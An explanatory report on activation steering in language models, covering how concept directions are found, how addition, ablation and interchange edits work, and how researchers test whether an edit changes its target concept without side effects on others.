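# Changing one concept inside a language model without changing others

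## Activation interventions, target concepts and auxiliary concepts

An activation intervention edits a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers use these interventions to study how a model works and to control its tone, its topic, or how readily it refuses requests. Using them for control is called steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights and is hard to undo, and prompting, which changes the input. Steering changes the activations, and a user can switch it off at any time.

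Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer questions in more formal English without changing the sentiment of its answers or its accuracy at arithmetic. Formality is the *target concept*, the property the intervention is meant to change. Sentiment is an *auxiliary concept*, a property the intervention should leave unchanged. An arithmetic test is an *auxiliary task*, on which the model should score the same with and without the intervention.

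An edit that is too weak leaves the answers as casual as they were, but one strong enough to make them formal often changes other things too.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a last step turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. The computation from embeddings to scores is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model makes one forward pass per token, adding each new token to the input before the next pass.

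Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most work on interventions relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer consists of blocks, each with two parts: an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. (Papers on steering usually call the whole block a layer.) Each part adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. The running total, the original embedding plus the output of every attention layer and perceptron so far, is the *residual stream*. The *activation* h is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

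Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an edit adds to h at layer 15 remains there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a single entry of h, such as entry 212, to represent formality. If formality has a simple representation, it is a direction that mixes many entries.

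### Concepts as directions

That last "if" is the working assumption behind most steering, and its name is the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the idealised picture as a weighted sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is a number for how strongly that feature is present. If w₁ were the direction for formality and w₂ the one for positive sentiment, a researcher could raise f₁, leave f₂ alone, and have a more formal answer of the same mood.

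Researchers disagree about how far this picture is true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, layer, concept and set of inputs. They also separate the claim that a concept can be read from h along a straight line from the claim that later layers use that information to produce the output.

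Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only approximate linearity, stable enough for an edit to have a predictable effect, rather than the full linear representation hypothesis. This seems right for the target concept. Guaranteeing that the auxiliary concepts stay unchanged requires more, because it also depends on how all the other directions are oriented.

### Finding a direction

A *probe* is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept off activations. For formality, one runs the model on many sentences with the labels "formal" and "informal", stores h for each, and fits a classifier to the stored vectors. The common choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a sentence is formal as

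p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the fitting procedure chooses w and b. The vector w, scaled to length one, is a candidate for the formality direction.

A simpler candidate is the *difference in means*. Let F be the set of formal examples and I the set of informal ones. Then

v = (mean of h over F) − (mean of h over I)

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) computed both kinds of direction for sentiment, using film reviews made by filling a template with positive or negative words. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) did the subtraction for formality, but on the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. For example, its data set pairs the formal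 "Are you posing a rhetorical question?" with the informal "Sounds like a rhetorical question :)".

The length of v is meaningful because adding v once to the average informal activation gives the average formal one. The length of the probe's w has no such interpretation. The two vectors may also point in different directions, though they point the same way if the activations scatter equally in every direction around their two averages. Otherwise, w tilts away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to formality, while v, the difference in means, is not adjusted for that variation.

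The subtraction removes what the two sets of examples have in common and keeps all the differences between them. The pair above differs in formality, but the informal sentence is also more cheerful. Researchers can prevent some of these unwanted differences when they collect the data. *A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) studied informal register in English, Hebrew and Russian using words that have both a plain and a slang sense, such as "sick" and "fire", so that the same word appears on both sides of the comparison.

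### Three edits

**Addition.** The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is then a *steering vector*, and the coefficient α is the *steering strength*. A positive α should make the answer more formal, and a negative α should make it less formal. The researcher must also choose a layer and the token positions at which to add the vector. Values of α from different papers are seldom comparable, because the length of v and the scaling both vary. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives v length one and multiplies it by a factor that evens out the differences in scale between layers. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) sets the size of the change to 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of the length of the activation it modifies.

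**Directional ablation.** Let u be a vector of length one. The number h·u is the amount of h that lies along u, and the edit subtracts exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Ablation has no strength to set, because it removes whatever component along u each activation has. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) applies this subtraction at every layer and token position, and notes that the sign of u makes no difference. Repeating the subtraction makes sense because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the stream. Ablation is useful for testing whether a model relies on a direction. It is a poor tool for making answers formal, since it sets the component along a "formality" direction to zero, and zero need not be a neutral value.

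**Interchange.** This edit, also known as activation patching, needs two inputs. The model runs on a source input, and the researcher stores an activation s. The model then runs on a base input, and part of its activation h gives way to the corresponding part of s. The documentation of the software library *pyvene* (2024) has a typical pair: "The capital of Spain is" as base and "The capital of Italy is" as source. For a single direction u, the formula is

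h′ = h + ((s − h)·u)u

To swap several directions at once, one collects them as the columns of a matrix P, each of length one and at right angles to the others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives the general form as h′ = h + PPᵀ(s − h). If P spans the whole space, h′ is s. In the running example, the base might be a casual question and the source the same question in formal wording. The advantage of interchange is that the model produced the new amount along u on a real input, whereas addition with a large α can push h to a value that no ordinary text would produce.

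To illustrate the difference with two-entry activations, let h = (5, 0) and s = (1, 8), and let u = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·u = 3 and s·u = 7.

| Edit | Formula | Result | Amount along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Addition, with v = u and α = 2 | h + αv | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Directional ablation | h − (h·u)u | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Interchange | h + ((s − h)·u)u | (7.4, 3.2) | 7 |

Each of these edits leaves the component of h orthogonal to u unchanged. This protects other concepts only in the edited vector at that layer, and only if their directions are orthogonal to u. Later layers compute with the whole of h′, and the formulas don't limit how the edit affects other concepts there.

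### What counts as auxiliary

The researcher must decide which concepts are targets and which are auxiliary, preferably before looking at the output. For example, an answer that loses its exclamation marks becomes more formal and, arguably, less cheerful. That change could be a success or a side effect, depending on the researcher's choice.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a gap for a verb. The target concept is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The auxiliary concept is the number of the nearby noun, "keys", which doesn't affect the correct verb. An edit that changes the model's representation of "boy" from singular to plural should leave its representation of "keys" unchanged. *Selectivity* is the degree to which an edit does this. Evaluations of steering usually cover a wider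 range of auxiliary tasks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scores side effects on language quality, on task capabilities, and on safety and reliability.

Terminology varies between papers. Canby and colleagues distinguish "targeted" from "non-targeted" properties, which matches this report's use of "target". Ong and colleagues call the steered behaviour the "source" and use "target" for every behaviour they measure, including side effects.

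### From probing to steering

Researchers first used probes to find out what a network represents. But a probe shows only a correlation, because information about a concept can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Canby and colleagues review this weakness. One response was to intervene by removing the concept from the activations, letting the forward pass continue, and checking whether the model's predictions change. An early removal method, from 2020, trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. Concept erasure later became its own field. Other methods overwrite the concept with a different value, such as plural in place of singular. Canby and colleagues call all these interventions causal probing.

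The idea of changing output by vector arithmetic developed separately. In 2013, researchers found that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Others later made faces from image generators smile by moving along a direction in the generator's latent space. By 2022, researchers also had steering vectors for language models, but finding each one took an optimisation run.

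*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removes the optimisation step. The researcher takes two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", pads them to the same number of tokens, and runs the model on each. Subtracting one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer gives a vector. The researcher multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, and the forward pass continues. The method takes very little compute because two prompts are enough, but every accidental difference between them also ends up in the vector.

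Later the same year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different endings: the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter, and the method adds it at every position after the user's prompt. This is again the difference in means, but with the examples matched one to one. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) treats the method as representative of steering methods in general. Panickssery and colleagues expected the average to isolate the target behaviour and cancel the rest, because only the answer differs within a pair.

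## How to tell whether an intervention changed only its target

To check whether an edit isolates its target, researchers measure how much the target concept and the auxiliary concepts each changed. They can measure both in the edited activation, using probes, or in the text the model then generates. Vectors unrelated to a concept sometimes change it too, so even good results on both measurements leave the cause uncertain, and researchers use control vectors to help resolve this.

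### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues measure the change in the activation itself. They score both selectivity, which concerns the auxiliary concepts, and *completeness*, which is how fully an edit changes the model's representation of the target concept. Neither is directly observable, so they train a classifier called a *validation probe* for each concept and compare its output before and after the edit.

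These probes need two precautions. Many edits use a probe to choose which way to move the activation. An edit tested with that same probe would pass almost automatically, because the edit works by changing that probe's output. Canby and colleagues therefore train the validation probes on separate sentences. They also remove some of these sentences so that the two concepts are statistically independent. If singular subjects tended to appear with singular nearby nouns, a probe for one noun could rely partly on the other, and it would register a change in "keys" when only "boy" had changed.

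The scores use the total variation distance δ between two probability distributions. For a concept with two values, δ is simply the difference in the probability of either value. When an edit tries to switch the target to a new value, the ideal is a validation probe that gives the new value a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − δ(probe after the edit, ideal)

For an auxiliary concept the ideal is no change at all:

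selectivity = 1 − δ(probe after the edit, probe before the edit) / m

Here m is the largest distance the probe could have moved from its starting point, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose that after an edit from singular to plural, the target probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary probe has moved from 0.8/0.2 to 0.6/0.4. Completeness is then 0.9. The auxiliary probe moved by 0.2, and the most it could have moved is 0.8 (from 0.8/0.2 to 0/1), so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is 1.35/1.65, or about 0.82. Selectivity falls here even though the edit only made the auxiliary probe less confident and did not change which value it gives the higher probability.

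The harmonic mean of selectivity and completeness gives a low score to edits that do very little. An edit that does not change the activation has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

### Six methods on BERT

Canby and colleagues used these scores to compare six methods on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in gaps in a sentence. BERT had to fill in the missing verb in Wikipedia sentences with subjects like "the boy with the keys". The target concept was the grammatical number of "boy", and the auxiliary concept was that of "keys". The table gives each method's scores in the last layer, at the strength setting with the highest reliability.

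| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | gradient-based, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | gradient-based, switches the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | gradient-based, switches the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
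| RLACE | linear, removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP (2020) repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it relies on. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes the activation to the other side of each one's decision boundary. The gradient-based methods come from research on fooling image classifiers. They train a nonlinear probe and change each entry of the activation, within a fixed limit, to make the probe predict the new value.

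The gradient-based edits changed the target well but badly damaged the auxiliary concept. Canby and colleagues think a flexible edit does unnecessary harm when a linear one would be enough. In layers 1 to 9, however, the gradient-based methods were the most reliable, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. No method did well in every layer, and for all of them, increasing the strength eventually made the edits less selective.

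BERT's behaviour supports the completeness scores. Without an edit, it gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 98.6% of the test sentences. At most of the edit strengths tested, AlterRep made the wrong form more probable nearly every time. The selectivity scores are less well supported, because the validation probe for the auxiliary noun was right only 88.4% of the time. About 82% of those nouns are singular in the test set, so a classifier that always predicted "singular" would do nearly as well. The probe for the subject was right 99.4% of the time. The study is also small by current standards, with one old model and two concepts of two values each, and its definitions have held up better than its results.

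### Why removing a concept scored worse than switching it

INLP and AlterRep share their probes, yet one has a completeness of 0.33 and the other 1.00. Part of the difference comes from what counts as success. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should have no idea whether the subject is singular or plural and should give each a probability of 0.5. For a concept with k values, the formula is

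completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(probe after the edit, equal probabilities)

With two values, a score of 0.33 means the probe still gives one value a probability of about 0.83. Some information may really have survived, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find and the validation probes were nonlinear. The removal methods had higher completeness when the validation probes were linear, but the ranking of the six methods stayed the same.

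Canby and colleagues favour a more basic explanation. An activation whose grammatical number has been switched from singular to plural has a natural counterpart, such as the activation for the same sentence with "boys" in place of "boy". But no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so an activation whose number has been "nullified" resembles nothing in the validation probe's training data. The probe's prediction on such unfamiliar input can be confident but meaningless.

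This objection undermines the low score as well as the edit. If the probe is unreliable on such activations, a score of 0.33 doesn't establish that the information is still there. One could retrain the probe on the edited activations, which is the usual test when the aim is to hide a concept permanently. Canby and colleagues decline to do so because they are studying the model as it is. Its later layers weren't retrained either, and they must also process activations unlike any they were trained on. This is a good reason to switch a concept's value rather than remove the concept when studying how a model uses it.

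### Measuring the change in the output

A probe can detect a change that later layers don't use. *RAVEL*, a data set by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), avoids this problem by scoring the model's answers. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has several attributes. For the 3,552 cities, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

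Suppose a researcher has found a part of the activation that seems to represent a city's country. The base prompt asks which country Paris is in, and the source prompt is a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher copies the "country" part from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, at the last token of the city's name. This edit is called an interchange. If that part does represent the country, the model should now answer "Japan". The researcher then makes the same edit on a prompt that asks what language people speak in Paris. If the part represents only the country, the answer should still be "French".

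*Cause* is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the source's value. *Iso*, for isolation, is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values, averaged over those attributes. They correspond roughly to completeness and selectivity. The overall score, *Disentangle*, is their ordinary average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, mostly on prompts that the model answered correctly without any edit. On entities held out from training, copying the whole activation scored 40.5%, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, and the best method, a learned subspace, scored 60.1%. These percentages look better than they are, because an edit that does nothing would score about 50%. Its Cause would be near 0 and, on prompts the model already answers correctly, its Iso would be near 1. The harmonic mean of the two would be close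 to zero. It is safer to read Cause and Iso separately, because Cause generally rose and Iso fell as the edited part of the activation grew.

### What ought to stay the same

Iso counts every change in another attribute as an error, but some of these changes are correct. An edit that moves Paris to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, because the country determines the continent. A perfect Iso for this edit requires the model to keep answering "Europe", which contradicts the new country.

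The dependence runs only one way, since moving Paris to Asia rules out France but leaves dozens of countries open. Language is a less clear case, because a French-speaking city in Japan is unlikely but possible. Researchers might want the model to keep "French", as strict isolation requires, or to switch to "Japanese", as a sensible person would infer for a city in Japan, and data can't determine which choice is right.

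None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried could separate country from language or latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. Changing country and language together is arguably reasonable, because the two are related. But a city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude, so changing one along with the other is plainly a side effect. The Iso score does not distinguish between these two cases.

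Output scores also don't show how a dependent attribute, such as the continent, changed. The edit may have overwritten a separate record of the continent in the activation, or it may have changed only the country, from which later layers worked out the continent. A validation probe at the edited layer can distinguish these cases, because it would detect a changed continent in the first and the original continent in the second. Probes and output scores are therefore worth using together.

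The two concepts in the BERT experiment avoid this problem because English grammar allows any combination of "boy" or "boys" with "key" or "keys". Few concepts that people want to steer are so independent. Before running a test, a researcher should decide which auxiliary concepts the target determines, and count only changes in the others as side effects. For example, a researcher who makes text more formal should expect fewer contractions but count a gloomier mood as a side effect.

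### Random vectors

Even if an edit raises the target score and leaves the auxiliary scores unchanged, any edit of the same size might have done the same, for instance by making the model less sure of its usual answer. The simplest control is a random vector. The researcher draws each entry from a normal distribution, scales the vector to the same norm (length) as the real one, and applies it in the same place with the same strength.

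In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran this control on contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength, all fixed in advance, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random ones. The score was the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two possible answers. The real vectors moved this probability by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, and the random vectors by about 0.001.

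This is strong evidence that the direction matters, but the test is easy to pass. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to any given vector. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosines between random vectors and a real steering vector in Qwen3-14B and found a standard deviation of 0.014. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) Beating such vectors shows only that the real one is better than directions with almost nothing in common with it. Many other directions might do nearly as well. In the same model, vectors with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect.

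Whether a vector passes can also depend on the layer and strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, use a stricter test. A vector for Paris must raise the probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random vectors must not produce the effect. They set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length to make it comparable across models of different sizes. When they chose one layer and strength by hand, 25% to 88% of concepts passed, depending on which of five Qwen3 models they used. When they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, 71% to 100% passed. Failure at a single setting is therefore weak evidence against a vector.

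### Matching the disturbance to the output

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore match control vectors by their effect on unrelated text. They run the model on neutral prompts with and without the vector v at strength c, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the steered probabilities for the next token are from the original ones. For small edits the average divergence is approximately

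½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one vector as for another of equal length, the first disturbs the output four times as much. Doubling the strength of the second makes them comparable. Luo and colleagues adjust c for every vector, real or random, until the divergence lies between 0.09 and 0.11. They never look at the target behaviour while doing so.

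One test compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random vectors. None of the random vectors had as large an effect, but their average effect was 26.5% of the real vector's. So if researchers had reported only the change from the unsteered model, they would have credited the vector with some improvement that a random disturbance can also produce.

Raj also matched random vectors for off-target divergence, and their average effect remained close to zero. One likely reason this differs from Luo and colleagues' result is that Raj's average includes steering both towards a behaviour and away from it. A general drift, such as a disturbed model agreeing less with users, would raise the measured effect in one direction and lower it in the other, so it would tend to cancel out. Luo and colleagues steered only towards less sycophancy, so this drift would remain in their average.

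### Shuffled labels

In another kind of control, the researcher keeps the real examples but randomly chooses which member of each pair counts as showing the concept, then computes the difference in means as usual. Because the texts and procedure are the same, the result should share any quirks of the data except the concept.

Luo and colleagues found that it often retains the concept as well. In their Qwen3-14B experiment, 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. To see why, let dᵢ be the difference between the activations in pair i, and let u be the direction of the real steering vector. Shuffling multiplies each dᵢ by +1 or −1 at random before averaging over the n pairs. Most of the average cancels, and its component along u has a typical size of

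(root mean square of dᵢ·u) / √n

The whole shuffled vector also shrinks, to a length of about

(root mean square of the length of dᵢ) / √n

Rescaling the vector to full length undoes the shrinkage. The typical magnitude of the cosine is the ratio of these two quantities, and √n cancels, so using more pairs doesn't help. If each pair's difference lies largely along u, a shuffled vector will usually have a large component along u or in the opposite direction. The formula predicted a spread of 0.61 for the cosines in this experiment, and the measured spread was 0.58.

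Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four had a cosine above 0.80 with the real vector. The shuffled comparison can still be a valid statistical test, but a larger effect from such a similar vector is poor evidence that the real one lacks specificity. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the result.

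The same leakage would explain a pattern in Raj's results. The shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average, as one would expect if they point with the real vector about as often as against it. But the real vector stood out much less clearly from individual shuffled vectors than from random vectors of equal norm. Its effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled controls in 72.5% of settings overall, and in only 53.1% for Llama 3.1. With random vectors, it exceeded that percentile in at least 90.6% of settings for every model.

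### When the name of the vector is wrong

A vector can outperform all these controls and still act on something other than the concept it is named after. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and another where the user is right, using two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector raised the score for correct answers when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. These results seem to reflect a general tendency to oppose the user, which comparing the vector with random ones would not have revealed.

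Vectors for other concepts are a more demanding control. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared vectors that make a model perform a task with other vectors of the same size. Llama responded selectively to the vector for translating English to Spanish. Qwen responded to the vector for changing present-tense verbs to the past tense, but also to several other structured vectors. Shih and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure a vector's specificity and can't infer it from how the vector was built.

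### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun (October 2026) turned this idea into a formal test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They targeted Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, which judges an act by how much welfare results from it. Each framework's vector serves as the control for the other's, and both are built in the same way.

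Comparing a vector with one for a competing concept can separate the target's effect from more general effects, which comparing it with a random vector can't do. Asking a model to reason as a Kantian changes at least two things: the model applies some ethical framework, and the framework is Kant's. A vector built by contrasting this request with a neutral one contains both changes. A random vector contains neither, so the Kantian vector could produce a higher Kantian score through the general change alone. A utilitarian vector also contains the general change. If that change affects the Kantian score equally under both vectors, subtracting one score from the other cancels its effect.

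Xu and Sun gave Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B moral dilemmas with one of two instructions. The neutral instruction asked only for a decision and a short justification, and the other also named and defined a framework. They built 48 vectors per model from the activations at layer 20, using three methods, one of which was the difference in means. They then used the vectors to steer the models on eight new dilemmas. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each framework, with no credit for naming a framework without using it.

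Specificity in this test is a framework's score with its own vector minus its score with the competing vector, averaged over the two frameworks. For example, if the Kantian score is 0.60 with the Kantian vector and 0.58 with the utilitarian one, and the utilitarian score is also 0.02 higher with its own vector, specificity is 0.02. The usual statistical test can't establish that such a difference is negligible, because it may miss a real difference when there is too little data. Xu and Sun used an equivalence test instead. They decided beforehand that a difference below 1/12 was too small to be useful, then checked whether the upper end of the plausible range for the difference was below 1/12.

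Prompting separated the frameworks almost completely, which confirmed that the scores could tell them apart. The same difference between the two instructions was 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model and on whether the instruction defined the framework or only named it. The vectors hardly separated the frameworks. All six combinations of method and positive strength fell below the margin in every model, and the highest upper bounds were 0.05 for Llama, 0.03 for OLMo and 0.02 for Qwen.

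In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantianism and utilitarianism. With the Kantian instruction, the scores were 1.00 and 0.00 respectively. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors both left the scores at 0.83 and produced nearly the same text. Across the experiment, between 5% and 59% of matched vectors gave word-for-word identical answers, depending on model and strength, and this can be checked without a judge. In Qwen, most of these identical answers also matched the unsteered answer, so the vectors often had no effect.

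Three settings had specificity close to zero, even though they had earlier passed a conventional test on practice dilemmas by raising the target's score, beating random vectors and preserving the quality of the text.

These results fit the geometry of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, which had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.90. We can write the two vectors as s + d and s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that distinguishes them. If the vectors have equal length and cosine c, d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length, which here is only 5% to 8%.

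Weakness of the vectors does not seem to explain their low specificity. At the full natural difference between the activations under the two instructions, the specificity of the difference-in-means vectors was still only 0.02 to 0.03. The largest strength in the main experiment was between a sixth and a half of that difference. Two pairs, both in OLMo, exceeded the margin at higher strengths or with other instructions. But in each pair the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score, and the pair passed only because the Kantian vector lowered it further.

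The method can work. Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5. At twice the natural difference, the vectors reached a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, and each moved the answers towards its own tone. Prompting for tone reached a specificity of 0.69 to 0.95.

Xu and Sun's main comparison used only eight dilemmas, but the result held when they repeated it on 24 more. The scoring is a greater worry, because a second judge from another model family gave scores for how Kantian an answer was that correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34), although its classifications matched the first judge's for every setting it scored. The finding that the two vectors are interchangeable seems solid for these models and this kind of vector, but the exact scores depend on the judge.

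The test compares the vector with one for a competing concept, which must be scorable on the same answers. The choice of concept determines what a pass means. If a formality vector outperformed a slang vector, it might still be producing only politeness. To find out, a researcher would build a politeness vector from the same casual sentences and score every answer for both formality and politeness.

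## Four senses in which two concepts can be separate

Researchers who report that a model keeps two concepts separate, such as formality and sentiment, may mean any of four things:

1. *Separate readability*: one probe or feature tracks formality and ignores sentiment, and another does the reverse.
2. *Orthogonality*: the directions for the two concepts are at right angles, so their dot product is zero.
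3. *Disjointness*: applying two edits together changes each concept by the sum of the changes that the edits cause separately.
4. *Selective control*: steering formality leaves sentiment as it was, and steering sentiment leaves formality as it was.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name causal selectivity for the last of these and writes it as

P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h)

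where v is the target's steering vector. The equation must hold for every activation h, every positive α, and every concept z that can vary freely of the target.

Selective control doesn't follow from the other three properties, even when all of them hold. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute

formality = h₁
sentiment = 0.5h₁ + h₂

Suppose a linear probe can read both formality and sentiment perfectly, and their steering vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Adding the formality vector raises formality by 1 and sentiment by 0.5, and adding the sentiment vector raises sentiment by 1. Adding both raises formality by 1 and sentiment by 1.5, which is the sum of their separate effects, so the edits are disjoint. But the formality vector still makes the text more cheerful. The vector (1, −0.5) would change formality alone, but it isn't orthogonal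 to the sentiment vector.

### Causal separability

Some concepts can't be separate in the sense of selective control, whatever the model does. In the RAVEL experiments, for example, no edit could correctly move Paris to Japan and keep it in Europe. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible, a condition that country and continent fail. They specify a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept's value. For male→female, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". English→French and male→female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because no word can switch to French and to Russian at once.

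Causal separability depends on the concepts and not on the model. To see how a model treats separable concepts, Park and colleagues look at its last step, where it scores every word. Let h be the final activation and g(y) the vector the model stores for word y, known as its unembedding vector. The probability of y is proportional to exp(h·g(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(g(queen) − g(king))

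Adding cv to h changes this by c times v·(g(queen) − g(king)). Suppose that the differences for all male→female pairs point in one direction, g_W, and that those for a separable concept such as English→French point in another, g_Z. Then v makes the next word more female without changing the odds of French against English if

v·g_W > 0 and v·g_Z = 0

Changing one concept without changing the other requires the steering vector for the first to be orthogonal to the vector used to read the second. Two steering vectors can be orthogonal to each other without meeting this condition, as in the example with two entries.

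*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason to distinguish the two kinds of vector. If one rewrites all activations in new coordinates, h′ = Ah for some invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av but a probe vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w). The product w·v stays the same, but the angle between two steering vectors can become almost anything. In some parts of a transformer, such as the queries and keys inside an attention layer, one can change coordinates this way without altering the model's output, so angles there depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights.

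### The causal inner product

The last step of a model has the same freedom. Multiplying every unembedding vector by A and every final activation by A⁻ᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training loss does not determine the angles between vectors. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a *causal inner product*, a replacement for the ordinary dot product that makes g_W and g_Z orthogonal for every pair of causally separable concepts.

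To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b

Here Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The steering vector for W is v_W = Cov(g)⁻¹g_W. Multiplying out gives v_W·g_Z = ⟨g_W, g_Z⟩, so at the last step, orthogonality in this sense and selective control are the same condition.

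Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts. For all but one (thing→part), the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and most exceptions were pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. Adding the male→female vector after prompts like "Long live the" raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

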